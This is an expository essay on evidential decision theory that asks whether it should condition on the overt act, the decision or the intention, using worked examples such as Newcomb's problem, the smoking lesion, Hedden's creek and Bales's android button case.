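# What evidential decision theory should condition on: the physical act, the choice or the intention

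## Evidential decision theory and the steps from deliberation to movement

Decision theory is the study of how a person should choose when she is unsure what will follow. For each option, the standard method gives every possible outcome a utility, which is a number for how much she wants it, multiplies that number by a probability and adds up the results. The sum is the option's expected utility, and a rational agent takes an option with the highest sum. Evidential and causal decision theorists agree on all of this but disagree about which probability to use.

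Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of an outcome conditional on an option, which is how likely the agent would think the outcome if she learned that she was taking the option. An agent who follows EDT therefore picks the option that would be the best news. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses a probability that reflects only what the option would bring about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, CDT is the prevailing view among those who distinguish the two.

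A further question within EDT is what the agent should imagine learning when she considers an option. She could imagine learning that her hand has lifted a cigarette to her mouth, that she has chosen to smoke, or that she has formed an intention to smoke. These three facts can differ in what they indicate about her health.

### Two ways to fill in the sum

Write A for an option and O for the possible outcomes, described so that exactly one of them will occur. The news value of A is

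V(A) = Σ P(O | A) × U(O),

where the sum runs over the outcomes and U(O) is the utility of each. The conditional probability P(O | A) is P(O & A) divided by P(A), which makes sense only if P(A) is above zero.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a simple example. A student wonders whether to study for an exam. If she studies, she has no fun, and passing is worth 1 to her and failing −8. If she does not study, she has fun, and passing is worth 5 and failing −2. She gives herself a 90 per cent chance of passing if she studies and a 20 per cent chance if she does not. The news value of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

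Studying is here both a sign of passing and a cause of it, and nobody objects to the answer. The trouble starts with options that are signs of something good without helping to produce it. Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, a note from one philosopher to another that dates from May 1972, conceded that an action can make a desirable state more probable in this purely evidential way, and added that "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for performing it. He proposed to replace the conditional probability with the probability of a conditional:

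EUc(A) = Σ P(A > O) × U(O).

A > O is the statement that if the agent were to do A, O would happen. If A has no influence on O, the probability of A > O equals the probability of O, even if the two are strongly correlated.

Causal decision theorists have since written the formula in several other ways. In Lewis's version, the agent considers hypotheses K about how the things she cares about depend causally on what she does. She weights each hypothesis by its unconditional probability, so that EUc(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K & A). *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend 2022) instead uses P(O | do(A)), the probability of O when something makes A happen from outside and so cuts A off from its usual causes. These versions can give different results in unusual cases, but they agree in the cases below.

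None of these formulas specifies what sort of thing A is. Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its classical statement in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), built his theory on a single set of propositions. As the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* explains, he left it to whoever applies the theory to sort them into acts, states and consequences. Any proposition with a probability above zero has a news value, including the propositions that it will rain tomorrow, that she smokes and that she chooses to smoke. The mathematics works equally well for all of them, so the choice between them needs some other justification.

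### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

Two stock cases separate EDT from CDT. The physicist William Newcomb invented the first, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted that she would take both. She knows all this.

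Suppose that she is 95 per cent confident in the prediction. The news value of taking one box is then 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000, and the news value of taking both is 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000. EDT therefore favours one box, and with these sums of money it would do so at any confidence above 50.05 per cent. The causal calculation favours both boxes, because her taking one box or two has no influence on what the predictor did earlier. If q is the probability that the million is there, one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and both boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of q.

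Evidentialists point out that people who take one box nearly always leave rich. Causalists answer that the box was already full when those people chose, and that each of them passed up a further $1,000. They add that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both boxes whether it was full or empty, so the agent seems able to follow her advice without hearing it. The dispute remains unsettled after more than fifty years.

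The second case replaces the predictor with a biological cause. Suppose a brain lesion (a gene in some versions) causes cancer and also makes people smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers then get cancer more often than others, but smoking isn't the cause. Tobacco companies promoted a story of this kind in the 1950s. By the time of the dissertation *Rational Decision Theory* (1983), "Fisher's smoking gene problem", named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, was one of the well-known counterexamples to theories like Jeffrey's.

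*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the agent a value of 1 for smoking and −10 for cancer. She thinks cancer is 80 per cent likely if she smokes and 20 per cent likely if she does not, so the news value of smoking is −7 and that of abstaining is −2. If she follows EDT, she abstains, giving up a harmless pleasure to avoid a bad sign. A causalist tells her to smoke, since smoking is better by 1 whether or not she has the gene. Vassend calls the EDT reasoning here naive because it uses the bare correlation. More sophisticated evidentialists first hold fixed whatever explains the correlation, and may then reach the causalist's answer.

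In this textbook version, the gene works by giving people a desire to smoke. But the calculation uses only the figures of 80 and 20 per cent, and these could be the same if the gene moved people's hands to the packet without affecting their desires or choices.

### From deliberation to outcome

An ordinary action has several stages. The agent starts with beliefs and desires. She deliberates, which is to say that she weighs what she might do in the light of them. A decision, or choice, is the mental event that ends the deliberation in favour of one course. It usually produces an intention, the lasting state of being settled on doing the thing. The intention guides a movement of her body, the overt act, and the movement has an outcome. In order:

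beliefs and desires → deliberation → decision → intention → movement → outcome

The whole sequence can take less than a second, as when somebody accepts a cigarette from a friend, or it can take months. A smoker who decides in January to give up at Easter has the intention throughout February but has not yet acted on it.

"A" could stand for any of the last three steps before the outcome, which are the decision, the intention and the movement. Often it doesn't matter which. If the agent is certain that she will smoke when, and only when, she chooses to, then P(O | she smokes) equals P(O | she chooses to smoke) for every outcome O. But people sometimes fail to do what they have chosen to do, because they forget, lose their nerve or press the wrong switch. Carrying out a choice is called its performance, and a performance that differs from the choice is a slip. If an agent gives some probability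 to slips, the two conditional probabilities can differ, and conditioning on the intention can give a third value if her decisions sometimes fail to last as intentions.

An act and the decision to perform it can differ in expected utility, and this does not depend on EDT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with no hidden cause or predictor, in which a driver comes to a flooded stretch of road. Driving through has a high expected utility because it is the quickest way to her destination. Deciding to drive through may have a low one because, for all she knows, the water is deep enough to swamp the car. "Driving through" implies that she reaches the other side, which her decision does not guarantee.

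Newcomb's problem is ambiguous in the same way. Nozick described a being who could predict an agent's choices, but the payoffs depend on which boxes the agent takes away. An agent might decide to take only the opaque box but clumsily leave with both. She then gets $1,001,000 if the predictor foresaw her decision and $1,000 if it foresaw her movements. The usual description leaves open which of these it foresees, because it assumes that agents do what they decide to do. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn drew a causal model of the problem in which the decision and its execution are separate events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 2012 that with this model even CDT favours taking one box, contrary to what most causalists believe.

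General definitions of an option do not settle the matter by themselves either. In *What are our options?*, Schwarz criticises a definition by Lewis, on which an agent's options are the most specific propositions she can make true at will. Whether she can move her hand at will, or only choose to move it, depends on how much she can take for granted about her hand.

### One lesion, two points of entry

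A calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. One person in five has the lesion. Everyone with the lesion gets cancer, and nobody else does. Cancer is worth −100 and smoking is worth +10. The agent knows these figures and regards herself as typical, but does not know whether she has the lesion.

In case one, the lesion acts on the choice. A person with it chooses to smoke with probability 0.8, a person without it with probability 0.2, and everybody does what they choose. Among 1,000 people like her, 200 have the lesion, and 160 of them smoke. Of the 800 without it, another 160 smoke. So half of the 320 smokers have the lesion, compared with 40 of the 680 abstainers, or about 6 per cent. The news value of smoking is 0.5 × (−100) + 10 = −40, and that of abstaining is about −5.9, so EDT favours abstaining. Since choice and act never differ, the agent gets the same result by conditioning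 on either.

In case two the lesion does not influence the choice, and people choose to smoke half the time whether or not they have it. But when a person with the lesion chooses to abstain, the lesion overrides her choice with probability 0.6 and she smokes. Suppose 200 people in a population of 1,000 have the lesion. Of these, 100 choose to smoke and do so, 60 choose to abstain but smoke anyway, and 40 choose to abstain and do so. Of the 800 without the lesion, 400 choose to smoke and 400 choose to abstain, and all of them do as they chose.

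Of the 560 smokers, 160 have the lesion, a share of 0.286. Of the 440 abstainers, 40 have it, a share of 0.091. If the agent conditions on the act, the news value of smoking is −28.6 + 10 = −18.6 and that of abstaining is −9.1, so she should abstain.

Now suppose she conditions on the choice. Five hundred people choose to smoke and 500 choose to abstain, and 100 people in each group have the lesion, a share of 0.2. Choosing to smoke has a news value of −20 + 10 = −10. Choosing to abstain has a news value of −20 + 1.2 = −18.8, where 1.2 is the expected pleasure of the cigarettes she may smoke despite that choice (a 60 in 500 chance of a pleasure worth 10). She should choose to smoke, because that choice has the higher news value.

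| | Lesion, given smoking | Lesion, given abstaining | V of smoking | V of abstaining | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case one, act or choice | 0.5 | 0.059 | −40 | −5.9 | Abstain |
| Case two, act | 0.286 | 0.091 | −18.6 | −9.1 | Abstain |
| Case two, choice | 0.2 | 0.2 | −10 | −18.8 | Choose to smoke |

The reversal is due to the 60 people who chose to abstain but smoked anyway. An agent who conditions on the act counts them with the smokers, which leaves an unusually healthy group of abstainers. "I abstain" is such good news in case two because it includes the news that nothing overrode the choice. The agent cannot bring that about by choosing, which is one reason some philosophers doubt that overt acts are options at all.

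A causalist tells her to smoke in both cases. Her probability for the lesion stays at 0.2 whatever she does, so smoking is worth −10 and abstaining −20. If the causalist evaluates choices instead of acts, the only change is that the value of choosing to abstain in case two rises to −18.8. This is because an outside force that made her abstain would defeat the override, while one that made her choose to abstain would not. In case two, her choice is not evidence about the lesion, so each choice has the same evidential and causal value.

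In case two, slips produce the reversal because the lesion causes them. Random slips do not have this effect. If one choice in ten miscarries at random in case one, in either direction and with or without the lesion, conditioning on the choice gives −41 for smoking and −4.9 for abstaining, and conditioning on the act gives −31.6 and −8.1. Evidential decision theory still recommends abstaining in both calculations.

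Anyone who conditions on choices therefore needs to know what people chose as well as what they did. In a variant with no slips, the lesion acts on the choice, so that people with it choose to smoke with probability 0.8 and people without it with probability 0.5. Among 1,000 people, 160 of the 200 with the lesion smoke and 400 of the 800 without it, the same figures as in case two. A survey of who has the lesion and who smokes would therefore give the same results in both cases. An agent who conditions on acts abstains in both, but one who conditions on choices should abstain in the variant and choose to smoke in case two. Choices are harder to find out than acts, because when the lesion overrides a choice, the choice leaves little trace in public behaviour.

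Changing what A stands for therefore alters the advice in case two but not in case one. In case one, the lesion has already had its effect by the time the agent chooses, so her choice is as bad a sign as the cigarette. An evidentialist who thinks that she should smoke in case one has to look earlier in the chain, for instance to an urge that she can feel before she chooses and that already gives her the evidence her choice would have given.

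## The option as an overt act

We ordinarily speak of people as choosing between things they might do, such as smoking or not smoking, or taking one box or two. If that is right, the A in P(O | A) is an overt act.

### Making a proposition true

In 1965, Jeffrey defined an act as "a proposition which is within the agent's power to make true if he pleases" (quoted in Hedden 2012, *Consistency in Choice and Credence*). A proposition here is a set of ways the world might be, and an agent makes it true that she smokes by smoking. In *Chapter 4*, a later restatement of his theory, Jeffrey describes any choice as a decision to make some proposition true.

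The main alternative was Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which treats an act as a function that assigns an outcome to each possible state of nature. For Savage, acts and states were different kinds of thing. Jeffrey treated them as the same kind because he regarded the agent as part of nature. An act can then have a probability and count as evidence about the rest of the world. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, adopts Jeffrey's framework partly because Newcomb's problem is hard to treat without such evidential connections.

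An agent who decides to smoke also makes it true that she decides to smoke. So someone who thinks options are overt acts has to add that the proposition should describe what the agent does in the world.

Lewis (1981) defines an agent's options as the most specific propositions she can make true at will. On his definition, they also form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true in any possible situation. If she can raise either hand, "raising a hand" is not a separate option from "raising the left hand" and "raising the right hand", because those two are more specific.

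There are good reasons to treat options as overt acts. Most of what people care about depends on what they do. A smoker enjoys the cigarette, not her choice of it, and the money in Newcomb's problem depends on which boxes the agent carries away. When they deliberate, they think about cigarettes and boxes, and seldom about their own decisions. Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, defends overt options and observes that in practice people decide on and evaluate everyday actions.

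Acts also suit EDT because they are easier to observe than choices. Medical surveys record who smokes, so an agent can often read P(cancer | smoking) off a table. A doctor can also count a patient's cigarettes, and a bystander can see whether somebody left with one box or two.

### Conditions on a set of options

An agent can do many things, and each can be described in many ways. Schwarz proposes conditions that a set of options should meet, starting with what it means for an agent to be able to do something. A hiker at a junction can turn left or right, because which way she goes depends on her beliefs and desires. Someone who falls out of a helicopter will reach the ground whatever she believes or wants. Schwarz therefore calls a decision available if some possible change in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it. The agent can make a proposition true if some available decision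 would bring it about.

He then states three conditions:

- **Ability.** A proposition is an option only if the agent can make it true. Without this condition, the hiker's best option might be to lift off into the sky.
- **Cover.** For anything the agent can make true, there is an option such that, if she chose it, that thing would be so. A list for the hiker that had only "turn left" on it would fail this condition.
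- **Maximality.** A proposition is not an option if another option entails it. This removes "raising a hand" from the list when "raising the left hand" is on it.

Schwarz relies on the intuitive appeal of these conditions and does not prove them. The conditions do not settle how much a description of an act should contain. Somebody who eats a berry may also be eating a blueberry and eating on a Sunday, and she may not know either fact.

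### Where the conditional probability goes wrong

In Schwarz's main example, a walker finds a shrub with blueberries on it but thinks they may be the poisonous berries of the tutsan plant. Suppose she gives each possibility a probability of 0.5, and that eating a blueberry is worth 5 to her, poisoning −100 and walking on 0. The news value of eating a berry is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−100) = −47.5, so she should walk on. But since the berries are blueberries, she can also make it true that she eats a blueberry. The probability of poisoning given that she eats a blueberry is zero, so this proposition has a news value of 5. It would still be 5 if she were almost certain that the berries were poisonous.

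Causal decision theory has the same difficulty, because supposing that she eats a blueberry already involves supposing that the berry is harmless. The mistake is in the description of the option, so using a different kind of probability does not correct it.

Lewis's definition faces a more general form of this problem. Suppose an agent can raise her hand. Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon, so by raising her hand she can also make it true that she raises her hand and Caesar crossed the Rubicon. This is more specific than "she raises her hand", which therefore does not qualify as an option. The same reasoning applies to everything else she might do, so all her options would entail that Caesar crossed. They would not form a partition, because none would cover the possibility that he did not. Schwarz imagines a quiz show in which raising a hand is a bet that Caesar crossed. Given the longer proposition,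 the contestant is certain to win, however little she knows about Roman history.

One might object that she does not make the longer proposition true, because she has no influence on Caesar. Schwarz answers that "she raises her hand" is itself equivalent to the conjunction "she has a hand, and she either has no hand or raises it". When she is choosing whether to raise or lower her hand, she has no more influence on whether she has one than on what Caesar did.

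This matters when the agent is not certain that she can move her body. Suppose she assigns a probability of 0.001 to being either paralysed or a brain in a vat, and either would be worth −10,000 to her. Raising her arms takes a slight effort, worth −1, and has no other consequences. If her arms work, the probability that she raises them is 0.5. Given that she raises her arms, the probability that she is paralysed or in a vat is zero, so raising them has a news value of −1. Given that she does not raise them, that probability is 0.001 / 0.5005, or about 0.002, so the news value is about −20. According to EDT, she should therefore raise her arms.

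Her wish not to be paralysed is no reason to raise her arms, since raising them would not prevent paralysis. In case two of the smoking lesion, abstaining gained value in a similar way, because it included the news that nothing had overridden the agent's choice. A causalist could ignore that news, since a person can have the lesion and still abstain. But nobody can raise her arms while being a brain in a vat, so, as Schwarz points out, the probability of being one is zero on the causal supposition that she raises her arms, just as it is conditional on her raising them.

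The option contains too much information in the berry and arm cases, but it can also contain too little. Suppose someone gains 10 if she closes her eyes unintentionally and loses 10 if she closes them intentionally. She cannot make herself close them unintentionally, so she should keep them open. She thinks there is a 9 per cent chance that they will close by accident and a 1 per cent chance that she will close them on purpose. The probability that the closing is accidental, given that they close, is then 0.9. Closing her eyes therefore has a news value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8, compared with zero for keeping them open. But if she closes them because of this higher news value, she does so on purpose and loses 10.

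The figure of 8 also depends on her not expecting to follow the advice. If she came to think it 50 per cent likely that she would close her eyes on purpose and 5 per cent likely that they would close by accident, closing them would have a news value of about −8, even though the physical movement is the same in both calculations.

In Hedden's example, a hiker named Jane reaches a raging creek. She can ford it, walk upstream to look for an easier crossing, or turn back. Fording the creek implies reaching the other side, and it has the highest expected utility of the three. But the water is fast and up to mid-thigh, and she seriously doubts that she can get across. Hedden concludes that she ought not to ford it and would not be irrational to decline.

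Jane, like the driver at the flooded road, may set out and fail to get across. But the probability that she tries to ford the creek and fails, given that she fords it, is zero. Suppose reaching the far side is worth 10, failing is worth −50, turning back is worth 0, and she thinks her chances are even. Fording then has a news value of 10. If she allows for failure, the value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−50) = −20. Hedden also uses the creek example to ask whether an agent's options depend on what she can do or on what she believes she can do.

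Hedden compares Jane with Twin Jane, who has the same beliefs and desires but is too weak to ford the creek. If options are the things an agent can in fact do, Jane ought to ford the creek and Twin Jane ought to turn back, although neither can tell which of the two she is. If options are the things an agent believes she can do, an overconfident Twin Jane ought to do something impossible. If options are the things an agent knows she can do, the two women's options still differ when both believe they can cross, because only Jane knows it. Hedden wants options that the agent can take and believes she can take, and that are the same for any two people with the same beliefs and desires. Fording the creek cannot meet all three demands.

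Hedden presents the creek as a counterexample to Jeffrey and Lewis. Schwarz, in *What are our options? (again)*, replies that fording the creek is not an option on Lewis's definition. If one option entails that Jane is strong enough to cross, some other option has to cover the possibility that she is not, and she cannot make that true. Schwarz is right about the definition, but his reply does not save it because, as he acknowledges, the same argument often leaves an agent with no options at all.

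### Replies in defence of overt acts

A defender can describe the acts more weakly. The walker's option is to eat a berry from the shrub, the contestant's is to raise her hand, and Jane's is to step into the water. Schwarz once proposed such a rule: an option must not entail anything that the agent neither controls nor is sure of. This deals with all three cases. Koon goes further and takes options to be precise combinations of bodily and mental movements. An agent can usually count on making these movements more than on crossing a creek.

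The reply works less well for the arms. To avoid implying that the agent has working arms, the defender would have to weaken "she raises her arms" to "if she has working arms, she raises them". The alternative becomes "if she has working arms, she keeps them down". Both are true if she has no working arms, so they no longer exclude each other. To distinguish the two options in that case, the defender needs something that differs between them even when no arm moves. The obvious candidate is what she has decided, which is not an overt act.

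Cover makes this harder. Jeffrey described a marksman who adjusts his posture to the wind and the quality of his rifle. In effect he chooses among thousands of slightly different positions of his joints. His options must be specific enough to distinguish all of these, but they must not imply anything he is unsure of about his body or rifle. Making the descriptions less specific makes the second requirement easier to meet but the first harder.

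Weak descriptions can also bring in facts that the agent doesn't know. In an example from Schwarz, Bob faces a button that is a light switch, though he isn't certain that it is. He will win a prize if he presses it and it is a light switch, or if he doesn't press it and it isn't. By pressing it, he makes it true that he presses it if and only if it is a light switch. This proposition doesn't entail that the button is a light switch, or that it isn't, but conditional on it Bob is certain to win. Yet if he thinks the button is 80 per cent likely to be a light switch, he should be only 80 per cent confident of winning when he presses it. Schwarz came to doubt his earlier repair because it seemed not to exclude this proposition.

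The defender might instead require the agent to be certain of her abilities. Under this condition, which Schwarz calls Modal Certainty, a proposition is an option only if the agent gives probability 1 to the hypothesis that she can make it true. Jeffrey came close to it in later work, and J. H. Sobel was its most prominent defender in print. The condition excludes eating a blueberry and fording the creek, because the walker is not certain that she can do either.

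Merely believing that one can perform an act would not be enough to make it an option. Koon mentions someone who believes, without being certain, that she can walk a tightrope across a canyon. If she is right, walking it might be her best option, but it seems reasonable to avoid the risk. According to Koon, Hedden later gave up his belief condition because of this kind of uncertainty, a problem that the philosopher John Pollock also took up.

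Requiring certainty does not exclude every bad description. Suppose the walker has two berries in front of her and knows that one is a blueberry and the other a tutsan berry, but not which is which. She can be certain that some decision available to her would lead to her eating the blueberry, so eating the blueberry passes the test, and the probability of poisoning given that she does so is still zero. Schwarz considers a condition that excludes this description, Deliberational Certainty, which requires that the agent be able to become rationally certain of the proposition merely by making a decision. Eating the blueberry fails this condition because no decision could make the walker certain that she was eating the blueberry.

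Both conditions are hard to meet. An agent who gives a probability of 0.001 to paralysis is not certain that she can raise her arms, and she could not become certain by deciding to. If she looks hard enough for ways she might fail, few overt acts will remain as options. Neither condition helps with the case of closing one's eyes, because an agent can be certain that she is able to close them. The defender needs a more specific description here, "intentionally closing her eyes", which has a news value of −10. Maximality would then remove plain "closing her eyes" from the list of options. But an option described this way includes the intention as well as the movement.

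The most modest defence is that treating overt acts as options is a simplification that seldom does harm. Jeffrey says in *Chapter 4* that one may "bungle" an attempt to make a proposition true, and that calling "pure acts" options is shorthand. Schwarz does not think overt acts are options strictly speaking, but he agrees that ordinary descriptions of them usually serve well enough. A decision table for a hiker at a junction leaves out the possibilities that she sits down and tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis or that she is a brain in a vat, and including these would rarely change the advice.

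This works in the arms example if the agent leaves the remote possibilities out of both rows of the table. Raising her arms is then worth −1 and keeping them down is worth 0, so she keeps them down. The earlier calculation went wrong because it counted paralysis against only one option.

Treating the option as an overt act works less well when failure is likely or costly. Jane's chance of failing contributes 0.5 × (−50) = −25 to the value of trying to cross, and she cannot reasonably ignore it. Leaving out the overridden choices likewise reverses the advice in case two of the smoking lesion. Schwarz would replace "eating a berry" with "deciding to eat a berry" where failure is a serious possibility, or where it matters what the agent decides as well as what she does.

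## The option as a decision or an intention

Hedden goes further than Schwarz and thinks that an agent's options are always decisions. On his view, Jane's options are deciding to ford the creek, deciding to walk upstream and deciding to turn back, and EDT should compare the news values of these decisions. Fording the creek is never itself one of her options.

Schwarz lists earlier versions of the idea in two papers by Sobel (1971 and 1983), one by Paul Weirich (1983) and a chapter of a 1999 book by James Joyce. Weirich pointed out that people often decide now what to do later, such as what to cook for dinner. The immediate result is an intention, and no part of the body has to move. The decision itself can also be the source of the benefit, since someone who is anxious about a choice may have good reason to settle it just to stop worrying.

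### Hedden's argument

Suppose your friend has a headache and you have some pills. You have good reason to believe they are painkillers, but they are actually rat poison. In one sense you ought to hand them over, because that is sensible given what you believe. Hedden calls this the subjective "ought" and says it is meant to guide the agent, determine whether she deserves criticism, and help predict what a rational person will do.

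He derives three demands on options from these jobs. The agent must be able to take the option (the ability condition), because advice to do the impossible is useless and nobody would blame her for not following it. She must believe that she can take it, because otherwise, like Jane at the creek, she is in no position to know that she ought to. And her options must depend only on her beliefs and desires (supervenience), because otherwise we would have to predict that Jane will wade in and Twin Jane will go home.

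Hedden defines an agent's options as all the propositions of the form "she decides now to do X" that she can make true. These have to exclude one another, so "decides to do X" means she decides to do X and nothing more. Deciding to ford the creek is therefore a different option from deciding to ford it and then camp.

Whether decisions meet the three conditions depends on what limits a person's power to decide. According to the philosopher Michael Bratman, a person can decide to do anything unless she believes she would fail to do it even if she decided to. Jane has doubts about fording the creek but does not believe she would fail, so she can decide to ford it. A stricter view requires her to believe she would succeed. Desires might also limit what people can decide, since some may be too averse to murder to decide on it. Some readers attribute to Elizabeth Anscombe the view that there are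 no limits. On that view, a prisoner could decide not to betray his comrades even though he knows he will break under torture.

On all of these views, two people with the same beliefs and desires can make the same decisions. If they know their own minds, they also know which decisions they can make. Hedden concludes that decisions meet all three conditions and that no other kind of option can.

### The news value of a decision

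Let D be Jane's decision to ford the creek, S her getting across and F her failing to. For any outcome O,

P(O | D) = P(S | D) × P(O | D & S) + P(F | D) × P(O | D & F).

Conditioning on fording the creek leaves out the second term. With the earlier utilities of 10 for getting across, −50 for failing and 0 for turning back, deciding to ford is better than turning back only if her chance of success is above five in six. She can add terms for losing her nerve on the bank or for anything else that might follow her decision.

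A decision can also have consequences of its own. In one of Hedden's examples, someone would rather stay at home than go to church tomorrow, but she believes that God punishes people who decide to stay away, though not those who oversleep. Suppose staying at home is worth 10 to her, going to church 0 and the punishment −50. Out of 1,000 such Sundays, she would expect to decide to stay at home on 20 and to go to church on 980, but to oversleep on 180 of those 980. Only 20 of her 200 Sundays at home would follow a decision to stay there, so staying at home has a news value of 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 5. Going to church has a news value of 0, so if her options are acts, EDT recommends staying at home.

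Deciding to stay at home has a news value of 10 − 50 = −40, while deciding to go is worth about 1.8, because she may oversleep. Hedden thinks she should decide to go. It makes little sense to recommend an action that looks good only if she does not decide on it. As with closing one's eyes, changing the option to "deliberately staying at home" would only make the decision part of the option again.

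Hedden's other example comes from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. An academic is invited to write an article. Accepting and writing it would be worth 10, declining 0, and accepting without writing it −10. She thinks that if she accepts, there is only a 10 per cent chance that she will write it. Accepting is then worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8, so she should decline. But she is able to accept and write the article, and if we list that as an option, it is worth 10, so she should do that instead, which is incompatible with declining.

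The conflict arises because there is more than one way to divide up her acts. Hedden's definition gives her a single list of decisions. If she decided to accept and write, she would probably procrastinate anyway, so this decision is also worth about −8. On Bratman's view she cannot even make it, since she believes she would not carry it out. She should therefore decide to decline. This verdict is less lenient towards weakness of will than it may seem, because Hedden allows that we can criticise her for lacking self-control, or for having too little evidence that she lacks it, though not for the decision she makes in light of what she believes.

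### Decisions as intentions

Hedden does not say exactly what a decision is. Bales (2020), in *Intentions and instability*, suggests that deciding to do something is the same as forming an intention to do it. He argues that if we already accept that people form intentions, we don't need decisions as a separate category. Joseph Raz defended this view in 1975. As Koon notes, John Broome (2013) also restricts options to intentions, using an argument from supervenience.

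Bales follows Bratman and Richard Holton in treating an intention as a default that the agent will carry out unless she reconsiders and changes her mind. EDT can therefore condition either on her having formed the intention, which allows for the possibility that she will drop it, or on her still having it when the time comes to act, which excludes that possibility. Hedden's reasons for counting failed attempts also favour conditioning on her having formed it.

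### The Psychopath Button and the Blade Runner's Button

Bales argues that treating options as intentions answers a well-known objection to CDT, which Andy Egan published in 2007. In Egan's case, quoted in *Egan and Agents*, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would prefer a world without them, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live in a world with psychopaths than die. Egan thinks it would be irrational for Paul to press it.

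Paul thinks he is probably not a psychopath, and pressing the button would not make him one. CDT uses this low unconditional probability, so it recommends pressing. EDT uses the high probability that he is a psychopath given that he presses, so it recommends refraining. *Egan and Agents* mentions informal polls in which philosophers untrained in decision theory strongly agreed with Egan. Not everybody accepts the case as a counterexample to CDT. *Smokers and psychos* argues that if CDT is right about Newcomb's problem, it is right about Egan's cases too. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019) also defends CDT and calls the act CDT recommends only "seemingly absurd".

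Bales uses a version he takes from Holton. Lil lives in a future where androids often commit murder, and she can press a button that permanently deactivates all of them. She thinks she is probably human. But humans tend not to press such buttons, while androids have subconscious self-destructive tendencies that make them likely to press. Lil assigns a value of 5 to getting rid of the androids and −100 to her own death.

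| | Lil is an android | Lil is human |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −95 | 5 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

Lil's credence that she is an android is 0.01. If her options are acts, CDT gives pressing an expected utility of 0.01 × (−95) + 0.99 × 5 = 4. Refraining has an expected utility of 0, so she should press.

If her options are intentions, the same calculation initially favours forming the intention to press. But once she has formed it, she has strong evidence that she is an android. Bales raises her credence to 0.99, so keeping the intention has an expected utility of 0.99 × (−95) + 0.01 × 5 = −94, while dropping it has an expected utility of 0. Under CDT, she should now change her mind, if she reconsiders at all.

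To show that she would, Bales proposes a rule of thumb called Stakes. The agent compares how bad she thought abandoning the intention would be, when she formed it, with how bad she now thinks keeping it would be. She should reconsider if the later stakes are much higher and should not if they are much lower. If the two are similar, either is reasonable. For example, Gareth intends not to drive home after drinking because he might kill someone. When drunk, he thinks leaving the car would merely be inconvenient, so he should keep his intention. Intan intends not to dance when drunk because she would embarrass herself, but after a few drinks she thinks dancing would do her good. She may reasonably reconsider, since the stakes were never high.

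When Lil forms her intention to press, the continued existence of the androids is at stake. Afterwards her own life is at stake, so she reconsiders and decides to refrain. She should not reconsider this second intention, because she formed it to save her life and would be giving it up merely to get rid of the androids.

One of the three objections Bales considers is that forming an intention and then abandoning it wastes time and effort. He replies that if Lil foresees the change of mind, she knows that she will refrain either way. If changing her mind lowers utility by 1, intending to press is worth −1 and intending to refrain is worth 0, so CDT recommends refraining from the start. On Bratman's view of what people can decide, Lil could not form the intention to press if she were sure that she would drop it, so the result would be the same.

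Another objection appeals to what Bales calls Foresight, a rule against reconsidering an intention because of changes one expected when forming it. Lil knew that intending to press would make her think she was an android, so under Foresight she should not reconsider for that reason. Bales answers with the case of Charlie, a boy who finds girls uninteresting and resolves never to date them, although he has learned that his feelings will probably change. When they do change a few years later, he should obviously reconsider, so Bales concludes that Stakes outweighs Foresight when they conflict.

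The last objection is that CDT is a general theory of choice and should itself determine whether Lil reconsiders. Bales replies that people usually reconsider, or fail to, out of habit rather than by decision, and that CDT does not evaluate habits. He admits that his defence would not work for a broader version of CDT that evaluated them.

### What EDT recommends to Lil

The news values depend on how often androids and humans press. Suppose a million people are in Lil's position, and 10,000 of them are androids who do not know it. Of the androids, 9,800 form the intention to press, as do 99 of the 990,000 humans, and everybody acts as they intend. Androids make up 99 per cent of the 9,899 people who press, which matches the credence Bales gives Lil after she has formed her intention.

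Pressing then has a news value of −94 and refraining 0. The intentions have the same values as the acts, so EDT recommends refraining whether the options are acts or intentions. This remains true if Lil might change her mind. Suppose 90 per cent of those who intend to press drop the intention and lose 1, whether they are androids or humans. Forming the intention to press then has a value of 0.1 × (−94) + 0.9 × (−1) = −10.3. At any other rate, its value is still between −94 and −1. EDT never recommends pressing here, so it does not need Stakes to correct its advice.

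The act and the intention can differ if the androids' programming affects their hands but not their choices. Suppose that one in 10,000 people of each kind intends to press, which amounts to 99 humans and one android. They all press. The other 9,999 androids intend to refrain, but the programming makes 9,799 of them press anyway. Again 9,899 people press, and 9,800 of them are androids.

| | V of pressing | V of refraining | Advice |
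|---|---|---|---|
| Programming affects the choice, act or intention | −94 | 0 | Refrain |
| Programming affects the hand, act | −94 | 0 | Refrain |
| Programming affects the hand, intention | 4 | −0.93 | Intend to press |

In the second version, an intention to press is no evidence that Lil is an android. If she is one, her hand will almost certainly press the button whatever she intends, so intending to refrain would give her little protection. EDT therefore recommends the intention to press. CDT assigns the two intentions the same values as EDT does, because they are not evidence about what she is. Bales's argument for refraining does not apply here either, because forming the intention to press gives Lil no reason to reconsider. The original description of the case, in which androids are "likely to press" because of subconscious tendencies, fits the first version better.

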